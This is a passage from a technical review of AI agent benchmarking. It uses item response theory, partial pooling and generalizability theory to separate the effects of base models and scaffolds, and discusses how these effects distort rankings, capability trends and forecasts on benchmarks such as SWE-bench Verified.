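Another approach is to measure the base model without any scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* does this with Corral, a test framework that crosses three base models with two scaffolds in eight scientific domains. The researchers first gave each model questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires and used IRT to estimate abilities from the answers. They then used these abilities, the scaffold and features of the task to predict success in more than 25,000 agent runs. The ability estimates don't depend on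 the scaffold, but the method assumes that answering questions predicts agent performance in the same way for every model. In molecular simulation, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered 95% of the knowledge questions and 95% of the reasoning questions. As an agent, it scored 7% and 0% on the two versions of the simulation tasks with one scaffold, and 60% and 40% with the other.

### A scaffold that fails with one model

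In Corral's fitted model, reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that the base model determines performance and that the scaffold hardly matters. Averages over the 17 combinations of environment and task scope, weighted equally, look rather different:

| Base model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
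| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, while in the other scaffold it makes tool calls through a structured interface. The choice of scaffold made little difference to two of the models but changed GPT-OSS's result by about 2.5 logits, enough to move it from far below GPT-4o to well above it. On the task of building a surface for catalysis studies, GPT-OSS went from 0% to 100%, while Claude scored 100% with both scaffolds.

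The researchers compared eight formulas for predicting success. Two let the scaffold's effect vary with the environment or the scope of the task, but none let it vary with the base model. The 1.5% therefore describes the scaffold's average effect, and none of the formulas can attribute variance to an interaction between model and scaffold.

Formatting errors probably explain much of GPT-OSS's trouble. Malformed replies appeared in 41% of its runs, compared with 0.5% of Claude's. Common faults included invalid tool arguments and missing closing tags in ReAct. The researchers deliberately added no repair or retry step. A few lines of code might have removed most of the effect, which is a reason not to treat it as a lasting property of GPT-OSS. Even so, an analyst who relied on the ReAct runs would have badly underestimated the model.

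### Adding a model-by-scaffold term

The obvious extension is a term γₘₛ for how much better or worse a pair does than the sum of its parts:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θₘ + θₛ + γₘₛ − βⱼ

If γ can take any value for any pair of model and scaffold, every pair has its own ability, just as it would if each had a separate row. When every model has been tested with every scaffold, analysts usually fix this by making the γ values average zero for each model and for each scaffold. θₘ is then the model's average ability over the scaffolds tested, so adding another scaffold can change it.

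In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten base models in each of seven scaffolds on 274 office, data and software tasks, once each, with partial credit for partly finished work. This unusually complete table of 70 pairs leaves 54 degrees of freedom for testing whether model and scaffold effects add. Qwen3.8-27B averages 52.8 over all scaffolds, Goose averages 62.5 over all models, and the overall mean is 65.0. If the effects were additive, Qwen in Goose would score 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3. It scored 25.9, so the interaction is about −24 points. Kimi K3 in Claude Code scored 7 points below its additive expectation.

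The additive expectation has a root-mean-square error of 4.5 points over all 70 pairs, or 1.7 points without Qwen. If reruns of these tasks varied as much as reruns of Liu and Han's hardest ones, chance alone would produce an error of about 1.3 points. Additivity therefore describes nine of the ten models quite well but describes Qwen badly. Yao and colleagues traced Qwen's failures partly to its choice of tools and partly to runs in which it regained access to a tool but still didn't complete the task.

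They also tested whether knowing the interactions helps, by picking the best scaffold for each model using some of the tasks and comparing those choices with a single scaffold for all models on the remaining tasks. Matching scaffolds to models changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points either way, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. In these data, someone who cares about average quality could safely ignore the interactions, apart from avoiding a few bad pairs, while someone who needs complete results has some reason to match scaffolds to models.

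### Reversals

Some interactions come only from the choice of scale. If a scaffold adds 12 points to one model's score and 2 to another's, converting the scores to logits may show the same contribution to both. No such conversion can remove a reversal, in which one model does better in scaffold A and another does better in scaffold B. In the GAIA results, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better with the planner-actor-rater design and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first design. *Harness-Bench* has a larger reversal on its 26 tasks with images and other media. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 70.5 in Codex and 50.3 in OpenClaw, while Kimi K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. With so few tasks, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a 65-point difference between the two models' scaffold effects.

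Ge and colleagues also tried the formula θₘ + λₘθₛ, in which λₘ measures how sensitive a model is to its scaffold. With this formula, a good scaffold can help weak models more than strong ones. The scaffolds still rank in the same order for every model unless λₘ is negative, so the formula can't describe most reversals. Its AUC was no better than the plain sum's.

One scaffold can suit several models even when changing the scaffold reverses their ranking. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that such reversals could occur within a benchmark, yet OpenCode came closest overall to matching each model's best scaffold, and the gap was about the same for all three models in the crossed comparison. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 configurations across several benchmarks and found that the best scaffold for a model often changed with the setting, though some good pairings persisted. A γ term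 can represent a pairing that persists. If the advantage changes between benchmarks, the analyst needs a separate γ for each benchmark and more data to estimate them.

Ge and colleagues expect additivity to become less reliable as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. Thangarajah and colleagues found that models trained in one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, which shows how large the interactions could be.

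### How much data an interaction needs

Estimating an interaction takes far more data than estimating an average effect. An interaction is a difference between two differences (how much the scaffold helps model X, minus how much it helps model Y), so the errors of four scores add up.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models in five scaffolds followed banking conduct rules, with 156 cases per model-scaffold pair. The choice of scaffold clearly affected two of the models and made no detectable difference to a third. These separate results do not establish that the scaffold's effect depends on the model, because two effects of similar size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. The study's direct test for this interaction gave p = 0.07, which the paper describes as suggestive.

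By a rough calculation, an interaction has to reach about 1.05 logits to be statistically significant when success rates are around 90% and each pair has 156 independent cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 logits, an evaluator would need about 500 tasks per pair if success rates are near 50%, and about 1,400 if they are near 90%. Using the same tasks for every pair reduces these numbers, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel.

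With only one run per task, an analyst also can't tell whether a model-scaffold pair has a lasting advantage on those tasks or was lucky in that run. *MedicalHarness* ran all 25 pairs of five models and five scaffolds three times on each of 107 tasks, 8,025 runs in all, so it could estimate the model-scaffold interaction separately from run-to-run variation.

### Terms for particular tasks

A scaffold with a search tool helps more with recalling an obscure date than with repairing a program. A term δₛⱼ for each scaffold s and task j can represent this difference, which is differential item functioning between scaffolds. To estimate it, the analyst needs several models that attempted the same task in that scaffold and in others.

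The formula can include the earlier term u, for a base model's shared peculiarities, as uₘⱼ. Suppose model X fails a task in all three scaffolds when its ability predicts a 70% chance of success each time. Bad luck alone would produce this result less than 3% of the time, so the fit can attribute the failures to uₘⱼ. This requires the same model to attempt the same task several times, because a single attempt can't distinguish uₘⱼ from chance.

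| Term | What it represents | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| θₛ | The scaffold's average contribution | Models that link the scaffolds |
| γₘₛ | How well a scaffold suits a model | More pairs than the additive model uses up, with many tasks each |
| δₛⱼ | A scaffold's extra help on a task | Several models on that task in each scaffold |
| uₘⱼ | A base model's peculiar strength or weakness on a task | Several runs of the model on that task, preferably in different scaffolds |

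Few datasets have enough results to estimate all four terms for every model, scaffold and task. With 20 models, three scaffolds and 100 tasks, an analyst would have to estimate 300 values of δ, each from 20 results. Grouping the tasks in advance, for example into those that require a web search and those that don't, reduces that number. Two of Corral's formulas similarly let the scaffold's effect vary by environment or by scope. Cross-validation, which compares formulas by how well they predict left-out data, favoured a formula that let the effect of the model's ability vary but kept the scaffold's effect constant.

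### Partial pooling

So far the analyst has had to choose between assuming that every γ is zero and estimating each one from scratch. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. It treats the ability of a pair as a draw from a normal distribution around the additive prediction:

θₘₛ ∼ N(θₘ + θₛ, τ²)

The standard deviation τ (tau) describes how far a pair's ability typically departs from the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's contribution. If τ is zero, the statistical model reduces to the additive model of Ge and colleagues. If τ is very large, each pair has a separate ability, as in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, which treats each combination of model and condition as a separate test-taker. The fit estimates τ from the data along with the other parameters.

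When the other values are known, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the pair's own result and the additive prediction. The weight on the pair's own result is τ²/(τ² + e²), where e is that result's standard error. Suppose τ is 0.3, the additive prediction is 0.5 and the pair's own result is 1.3. With 100 tasks, e is at least 0.2, so the weight is at most 0.69 and the estimate is at most about 1.05. With ten tasks, e is at least 0.63, so the weight is at most 0.18 and the estimate is at most about 0.65. The more tasks a variant is tested on, the further its estimate can move from what its model and scaffold did elsewhere.

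Corral uses the same method for domains instead of scaffolds. It gives each model a separate ability in each domain, with a prior centred on the model's overall level plus a domain effect.

The independent four-axis rebuild of Epoch AI's index shares information across a model's reasoning-effort settings. It treats each setting as a separate test-taker with four abilities, and its prior ties those abilities to the base release's. The prior doesn't assume that more effort is better, since extra reasoning can also lower performance. It also links successive releases in a family and expects more improvement when they are further apart in time. The fit needs these links because only 6% of the cells in its table have scores, about six per test-taker.

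Without the links between related test-takers, repeated runs of that fit settled on two different sets of axes. With the links, all the runs found the same set, and the prediction of left-out scores improved by more than six standard errors. But the comparison adds both kinds of link at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from tying effort settings to their release. The rebuild also has no scaffold term, so differences between scaffolds end up in the abilities or in the noise.

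Pooling has weaknesses. If most models have run in only one or two scaffolds, the data contain little information about τ, so its estimate depends largely on the prior. A single extreme pair, such as Qwen in Goose, can also inflate τ and weaken the pooling for all the others. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal handles this better because it allows a few pairs to fall far from the sum while most stay close. Pooling abilities also doesn't account for peculiarities on single tasks, so the formula still needs uₘⱼ.

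Its main advantage over the plain additive model is that its forecasts for untested pairs have more realistic uncertainty. If τ is 0.3 and θₘ and θₛ together predict a 50% chance of success on a task, the pair's 95% range is about 36% to 64%, even if the analyst knows both values exactly. If the scaffold is new and contributions vary between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the range widens to about 24% to 76%.

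To narrow that range, the analyst would need to know more about the new scaffold than its name. Ge and colleagues treat scaffolds as labels and hope that later work will replace the labels with measurable features. Experiments that change one feature at a time could estimate each feature's effect. *MedicalHarness* includes a small scaffold built for this purpose, which lets researchers separately switch off the summarising of old context, the running plan and the direct listing of tools.

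## Does a reliable ranking of systems give a reliable ranking of models?

A benchmark can rank complete systems very consistently and still be weak evidence about which base model is best, because the interaction between model and scaffold (γ) is useful information for choosing a system but error for comparing base models. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, gives a separate reliability for each purpose from the same results.

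### Signal and error

The theory calls each set of similar testing conditions, such as the questions or the markers, a *facet*. The analyst estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from the test-takers, from each facet and from their combinations, then decides which parts count as signal for a particular claim. A test-taker's *universe score* is their average score over all the conditions the analyst wants to generalise to. Reliability is the variance of the universe scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

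*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of a writing test with several essay prompts and several raters. Writing ability has a variance of 0.25 across people. The variance is 0.15 for how well particular people do on particular prompts, 0.04 for how particular raters judge particular people, and 0.12 for everything else. If each person writes three essays and the same two raters mark them all, averaging divides these last three figures by 3, 2 and 6. The error variance is then 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, and the reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

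That figure applies if the examiner wants to know how well people write in general. If only these three prompts matter, a person's strength on them is part of what the examiner wants to measure. The 0.05 then counts as signal instead of error, and the reliability rises to 0.30/0.34 = 0.88 with the same essays and marks.

### Two formulas for the same results

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents. Most of the variances they estimate belong to terms that have already appeared in the formula for model and scaffold:

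| Variance | What varies |
|---|---|
| V_M | Models' average abilities across scaffolds (θₘ) |
| V_S | Scaffolds' average contributions (θₛ) |
| V_MS | How well a scaffold suits a model (γ) |
| V_MT | Models' strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks (u) |
| V_ST | Scaffolds' extra help on particular tasks (δ) |
| V_E | Everything left over, including chance |

For t tasks, each attempted in the same s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

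R(models) = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(ts))

For a ranking of systems on t tasks, it is

R(systems) = (V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_MT + V_ST + V_E)/t)

V_MS is error in the formula for models because a different choice of scaffolds would favour different models. It is signal in the formula for systems because a buyer who installs a system gets that particular pairing of model and scaffold. V_S doesn't appear in the formula for models because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged, as long as all the models run in it.

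Suppose that V_M is 1, V_MS is 0.5, V_MT is 1 and V_E is 3.29 (π²/3, the variance that chance contributes on the logit scale). With 100 tasks in one scaffold, the error variance is 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033 = 0.543, so the reliability is 1/1.543 = 0.65. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 1/1.5 = 0.67, because adding more tasks doesn't reduce the 0.5 that comes from using a single scaffold.

The same 100 tasks rank systems much more reliably. If V_S is 0.5 and V_ST is 1, the reliability for systems is 2/2.053 = 0.97. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, the scores rank about 95% of pairs of systems correctly but only 80% of pairs of models.

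### More tasks or more scaffolds

An evaluator who can afford 100 runs per model can divide them between tasks and scaffolds in different ways. With the same variances, the reliability of the model ranking is:

| Scaffolds | Tasks in each | Reliability for models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra scaffolds. With 20 scaffolds, only five tasks remain, and the models' strengths on those particular tasks become the main source of error. If every run costs the same, the best ratio of scaffolds to tasks is V_MS/V_MT, which here means about seven scaffolds and 14 tasks. Giving each of four scaffolds its own 25 tasks would raise reliability from 0.83 to 0.86, because each model would attempt 100 different tasks. However, the evaluator could no longer tell whether one scaffold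 was better than another or just had easier tasks.

Adding a scaffold takes work beyond the runs themselves, since someone has to connect it to the benchmark and check the connection. A faulty connection that affects only some models also adds to V_MS. The variance alone can't show whether a scaffold suits a model or cuts off its replies.

Medical schools face a similar choice when doctors rate students. Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, analysed ratings of 299 students, each rated twice by three doctors. They estimated a reliability of 0.24 for a single rating, 0.29 for ten ratings by one doctor and 0.76 for one rating from each of ten doctors. More ratings from the same doctor added little because most of the error came from which doctor did the rating.

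Other tests show the opposite pattern. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) studied practical tests of school science, mathematics and military job skills. Trained raters agreed closely, but performance varied so much between tasks that a reliable score required many tasks. In science, the results also depended on the testing method, such as watching a pupil do an experiment, reading the pupil's notebook or using a computer simulation. A scaffold is arguably closer to a testing method than to a rater, because it changes what the test-taker can do.

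The scaffold isn't always the main limit on reliability for AI models either. Gringras estimated a reliability of 0.25 for ranking five models on four safety benchmarks in four set-ups, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. Using eight set-ups and 12 benchmarks would raise the estimate to 0.51. With only five models, these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that adding benchmarks would help more than adding scaffolds.

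### Results from nine agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. They fitted a logistic model with a term for each source of variance. Many combinations of model and scaffold were missing, so they used Bayesian priors to stabilise the estimates. The table gives their median estimates. The "ceiling" is what the reliability for models would be if the number of tasks were unlimited.

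| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Scaffolds | Pairs | Reliability, systems | Reliability, models | Ceiling, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
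| USACO | 307 | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks systems reliably, but the reliability for models ranges from 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard. By the same normal approximation as before, the scores would put about 63% of pairs of models in the right order on Online-Mind2Web and 87% on CORE-Bench Hard, compared with 50% by guessing. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, the increase on τ-bench Airline. The two benchmarks with about 300 tasks are among the least reliable for models, while CORE-Bench Hard, the most reliable, has 45 tasks.

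The published variance shares match these figures only if each model is tested in one scaffold. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, for example, the shares give 0.52 with one scaffold and 0.68 with two, and the reported figure is 0.543. By the same calculation, raising the ceiling to 0.75 would take three scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified Mini, seven for GAIA and 17 for Online-Mind2Web, assuming the new scaffolds differed as much as the existing ones.

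Hardy and colleagues also estimate *inter-scaffold reliability*, the expected correlation between models' results in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). These two intervals don't overlap, so scaffolds fairly clearly preserve the order of models better on CORE-Bench Hard than on Online-Mind2Web. The intervals are wide, though, and the benchmarks in between are hard to tell apart.

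Scaffolds also differed in which tasks they helped with. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds vary more in this respect than models do. In Liu and Han's repeated coding runs, however, stable strengths on particular tasks depended more on the model than on the scaffold. One possible reason for the difference is that the leaderboard's scaffolds vary more in their tools than Liu and Han's three coding products do.

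### Pooling benchmarks

Some models do unusually well on particular benchmarks, which adds another source of error to a ranking meant to cover many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability for models from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of runs.

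A second scaffold would help here too. The pooled fit gives standard deviations of 0.78 logits for models' general abilities, 0.52 for a model's extra strength on one benchmark, 0.36 for how well a model and scaffold suit each other in general, and 0.55 for how well they suit each other on one benchmark. With these values squared, the pooled version of the formula gives a reliability of about 0.76 with one scaffold and 0.84 with two, assuming nine benchmarks with unlimited tasks. These reliabilities are rough because the 95% interval for the 0.36 runs from 0.05 to 0.61.

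After removing related benchmarks from the leaderboard data, Hardy and colleagues checked their adjusted model abilities against four other benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.463 for models' plain average scores (agreement on about 73% of pairs) and 0.789 for the adjusted abilities (about 89%).

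The improvement appeared on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and all four intervals for the improvement include zero. The comparison also cannot show that separating model from scaffold caused the improvement, because the adjustment corrects for differences in benchmark difficulty as well. Only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine benchmarks, so a plain average favors models that ran on easier ones.

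### How much the scaffold data can support

Six of the nine benchmarks had two scaffolds and the other three had three. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark. USACO had 14 model-scaffold pairs for 13 models, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, and one model isn't enough to estimate how much a scaffold's effect varies between models. The estimate of 0.375 therefore depends heavily on the prior. An alternative logistic fit without priors estimated the variance between models on USACO as zero. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models ran in both scaffolds.

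The formulas also treat the tested scaffolds as random draws from a wider population. The leaderboard mostly compares a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, a kind of contrast that produced some of the largest gaps in other studies. V_MS may be smaller for an evaluator choosing between two mature coding products. The variance shares from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for instance, imply a one-scaffold ceiling of about 0.88, although they come from only three models.

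Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If the models in the worked example were closer together, with V_M at 0.25 instead of 1, the same 100 tasks in one scaffold would give a reliability of 0.32 instead of 0.65. Hardy and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the recent leading models in their data. Even with a low reliability figure, GAIA might still separate a strong model from a very weak one.

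Counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model creates a further problem, because V_M then includes the effect of effort. Large differences between settings raise V_M, while near-identical settings lower it, so the net effect on reliability is unclear. Settings of one model probably also suit the same scaffolds, so the 54 entries contain less evidence about V_MS than 54 unrelated models would. Hardy and colleagues found that removing any one entry hardly changed the variance shares, but each removal left the other settings of the same weights in the data, so this check can't rule out the problem.

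Nearly all combinations of task, model and scaffold ran only once, so V_E mixes chance with lasting advantages. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the same theory to benchmarks scored by a language model, uses three runs per case for this reason. Both count as error when ranking models, so separating them would matter more for deciding whether to repeat runs than for the ranking itself.

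Reliability also depends on the scale. Hardy and colleagues measure it in log-odds, while leaderboards report percentages. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, a range in which small differences in percentage points become large differences in log-odds. SciCode's reliability is much lower when calculated from the percentages, so its second place in the table shouldn't reassure readers of the ordinary leaderboard.

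These weaknesses remain after pooling benchmarks. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, mainly because its specialised scaffold separates models unusually well. The case for spreading tasks over many benchmarks therefore depends partly on including at least one that separates models well.

### A study that found stable rankings

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, rankings stayed stable when the scaffold was new, but predictions of absolute scores got worse. Seven of the benchmarks come from the same leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used, and the eighth is Terminal-Bench 2.0.

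Ndzomga proposed making testing cheaper by running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task with pass rate p gives information about ability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, so tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail do little to separate them. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the benchmarks where it was usable. SciCode had only four tasks in the 30% to 70% range.

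To test the effect of a new scaffold, Ndzomga proceeded as follows:

1. Set aside every agent that uses one particular scaffold.
2. Choose a subset of tasks using only the results of the other agents.
3. Score the agents that were set aside on that subset.
4. Compare those scores with the same agents' scores on the whole benchmark.

The next table compares this test with an easier one that sets aside a single agent. For each benchmark, it shows results for the best method of choosing tasks. R² measures how well the chosen tasks predict the full scores, where 1 is perfect prediction.

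| Set aside | Rank correlation | Kendall's τ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| One scaffold | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

With a new scaffold, the subset still ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly, but it predicted their full scores much less accurately. This fits the theory, since a shift that affects every agent equally makes score predictions wrong without changing the agents' order. Hardy and colleagues also found absolute scores less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliabilities near zero on several.

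### How far the two studies conflict

An agent in Ndzomga's data is a model in a particular scaffold, so the stable ranking is a ranking of systems. This stability is consistent with the reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 that Hardy and colleagues found for systems. Ndzomga asked whether a subset of the tasks can replace the full set, while the reliability for models depends on whether results from one scaffold generalize to others.

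Suppose model X scores 70% in scaffold A and 40% in scaffold B, while model Y scores 55% and 60%. A subset of tasks that reproduces all four scores would pass Ndzomga's test perfectly. But X leads Y by 15 points in A and trails by 20 in B, so the ranking of the models in one scaffold doesn't predict their ranking in the other.

Both results can hold for one benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, Ndzomga's rule gave a rank correlation of 0.909 with a new scaffold, and Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.148 for models.

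Ndzomga's correlations are also high partly because the subset's results are included in the full score. If all agents were equally good and differed only by luck, their scores on k of n similar tasks would still correlate with their full scores at √(k/n), which is 0.66 for the 39 of 89 tasks kept on Terminal-Bench. The observed correlation of 0.984 is far higher, so the subset captures real differences between systems, but part of the agreement comes from counting the same runs twice. The total of 33 scaffolds also overstates the variety on most benchmarks, since 23 come from Terminal-Bench and each of the other seven had only two.

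The studies do conflict over one claim in Ndzomga's explanation of the results. Ndzomga proposes that a new scaffold roughly stretches and shifts the scores that models had in earlier scaffolds, mostly preserving their order. Ndzomga's two reasons are that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, and that scaffolds tuned to one family of models may be too few to matter on average. Ndzomga acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between these reasons. The data also don't test the claim itself, because the new agents' scores on the subset already come from the new scaffold.

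Ndzomga's argument is plausible for models far apart in ability, but much weaker for the closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard. With V_MS at 0.5, the difference between two models varies across scaffolds with a standard deviation of 1 logit. A model that is 2 logits better on average would fall behind in about 2% of scaffolds, while one that is half a logit better would fall behind in about 31%.

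*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites Ndzomga for the finding that rank order remains stable, without mentioning that the ranking is of systems rather than models. The distinction matters because the order of models from different companies can depend on the scaffold. In the paper's own results on the harder questions, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct for the Claude models but gave no clear advantage to the models from Google and OpenAI.

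A direct test would rank the same models separately in many scaffolds and correlate the rankings. In the small τ-bench comparison by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the leading Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. Chance could explain many of these changes, however. The complete table in *Harness-Bench* would allow a much better test. Since all its models except Qwen3.8-27B stayed close to the additive prediction, models whose average scores differ by more than a few points would probably keep their order under most changes of scaffold.

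## What does unequal elicitation do to trends and risk judgements?

A change of scaffold can distort comparisons over time even if it would not change the ranking of models. Evaluators tend to test each year's models in that year's scaffolds, so the rise in scores partly reflects better scaffolds. A forecaster who attributes the whole rise to the models will misjudge how fast they are improving.

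### Splitting a rise between model and scaffold

Suppose an evaluator runs an old and a new model in both an old and a new scaffold:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| New model | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Gain from the model | 10 points | 7 points | |

A published trend would usually contain only the 50% and the 65%, a rise of 15 points. The new model is 10 points better than the old one in the old scaffold and 7 points better in the new scaffold, so the model's share of the rise is 10 or 7 points, depending on which scaffold the evaluator holds fixed. Changing only the model adds 10 points and changing only the scaffold adds 8, for a total of 18, three more than the actual rise. Perhaps the new model recovers unaided from some errors that the new scaffold also catches.

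Converting to logits still gives two answers for the model's gain, 0.41 and 0.30. An analyst can average the two answers in points and credit the model with 8.5 points, but this is only a convention for dividing the overlap. The average can't be calculated from the two published scores alone. Running the old model in the new scaffold would supply one of the missing figures, if the developer still offers the old model.

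The full 15 points are the right figure for a customer who replaces the whole system, but the split matters to a forecaster because the two kinds of progress may continue at different rates.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Better scaffolds can raise the index because it uses each model's best score on each benchmark. But if they had added 5 percentage points a year to every benchmark score, they would account for only about 1 to 2.5 of the 14 index points, based on the slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML. Scaffold progress alone is therefore unlikely to explain the faster trend, although it could matter more on a single agent benchmark.

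### Epoch AI's new set-up for SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reran key models after its February 2026 upgrade of SWE-bench Verified, which produced the missing figure in the two-by-two table, the old model's score in the new scaffold. But it doesn't state in its changelog which models it reran or how much their scores rose. Even exact figures wouldn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because the software environments and token limits changed at the same time.

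gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post about the upgrade, compares Epoch AI's results only with developers' own and gives no scores from before the upgrade. In Epoch AI's scaffold, GPT-5.2 scored 74% and GPT-5.1 scored 68%, against the 76.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.1. The post attributes this eight-point gap to the scaffold, but the comparison can't establish that, because developers and Epoch AI may also have used different tasks and token limits.

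Epoch AI separates old and new results by version number, and its default chart starts with the upgrade, version 2.0.0. This avoids a false jump in the trend but leaves fewer old models to compare with new ones. Three smaller updates followed within a month, and Epoch AI left the existing results on the chart because it did not expect the updates to change them.

One of those updates added results from Claude Code and Codex. A trend line through the best result at each date could therefore reflect scaffold differences again, unless it uses only results from Epoch AI's own scaffold. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products to assess the most that current AI can do. It reports that switching scaffolds on this benchmark changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

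### A forecast with two levels of elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which found the gap between 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made two forecasts to deal with the problem. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues first fitted a straight line from release dates to Chatbot Arena ratings, then a logistic curve from ratings to benchmark scores. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added results from public leaderboards, where almost every result came from a different scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast therefore extrapolates the combined progress of models and scaffolds.

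Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025. The next table compares the forecasts for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified with results published in February 2026.

| | Forecast | Result | Model or source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 in one simple scaffold |
| High elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | Best published score |
| Gap | 33 points | 4 points | |

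The first result comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard, as reported in Willison's blog post *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), and the second from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Pimpale and colleagues used a different simple scaffold, so the match is loose, but that alone can't explain a 23-point error. Their high forecast was 6 points too optimistic. The forecasts were most wrong about the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds, which nearly disappeared. One likely reason is that developers trained newer models to plan, use tools and check their work, which earlier models had needed an elaborate scaffold to do. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that models trained to reason at length might beat their forecasts.

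The forecast dates for reaching 90% followed the same pattern. The high forecast was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. This was close: in April 2026, a co-creator of SWE-bench put the top score at 93.9% in a Hacker News thread about OpenAI's article. The low forecast was January 2028, but by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months earlier, the model-testing company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent.

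These scores may overstate progress in programming, whichever scaffold is used. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that the tasks and their solutions had leaked into training data, which would help a model produce a solution that a faulty test accepts.

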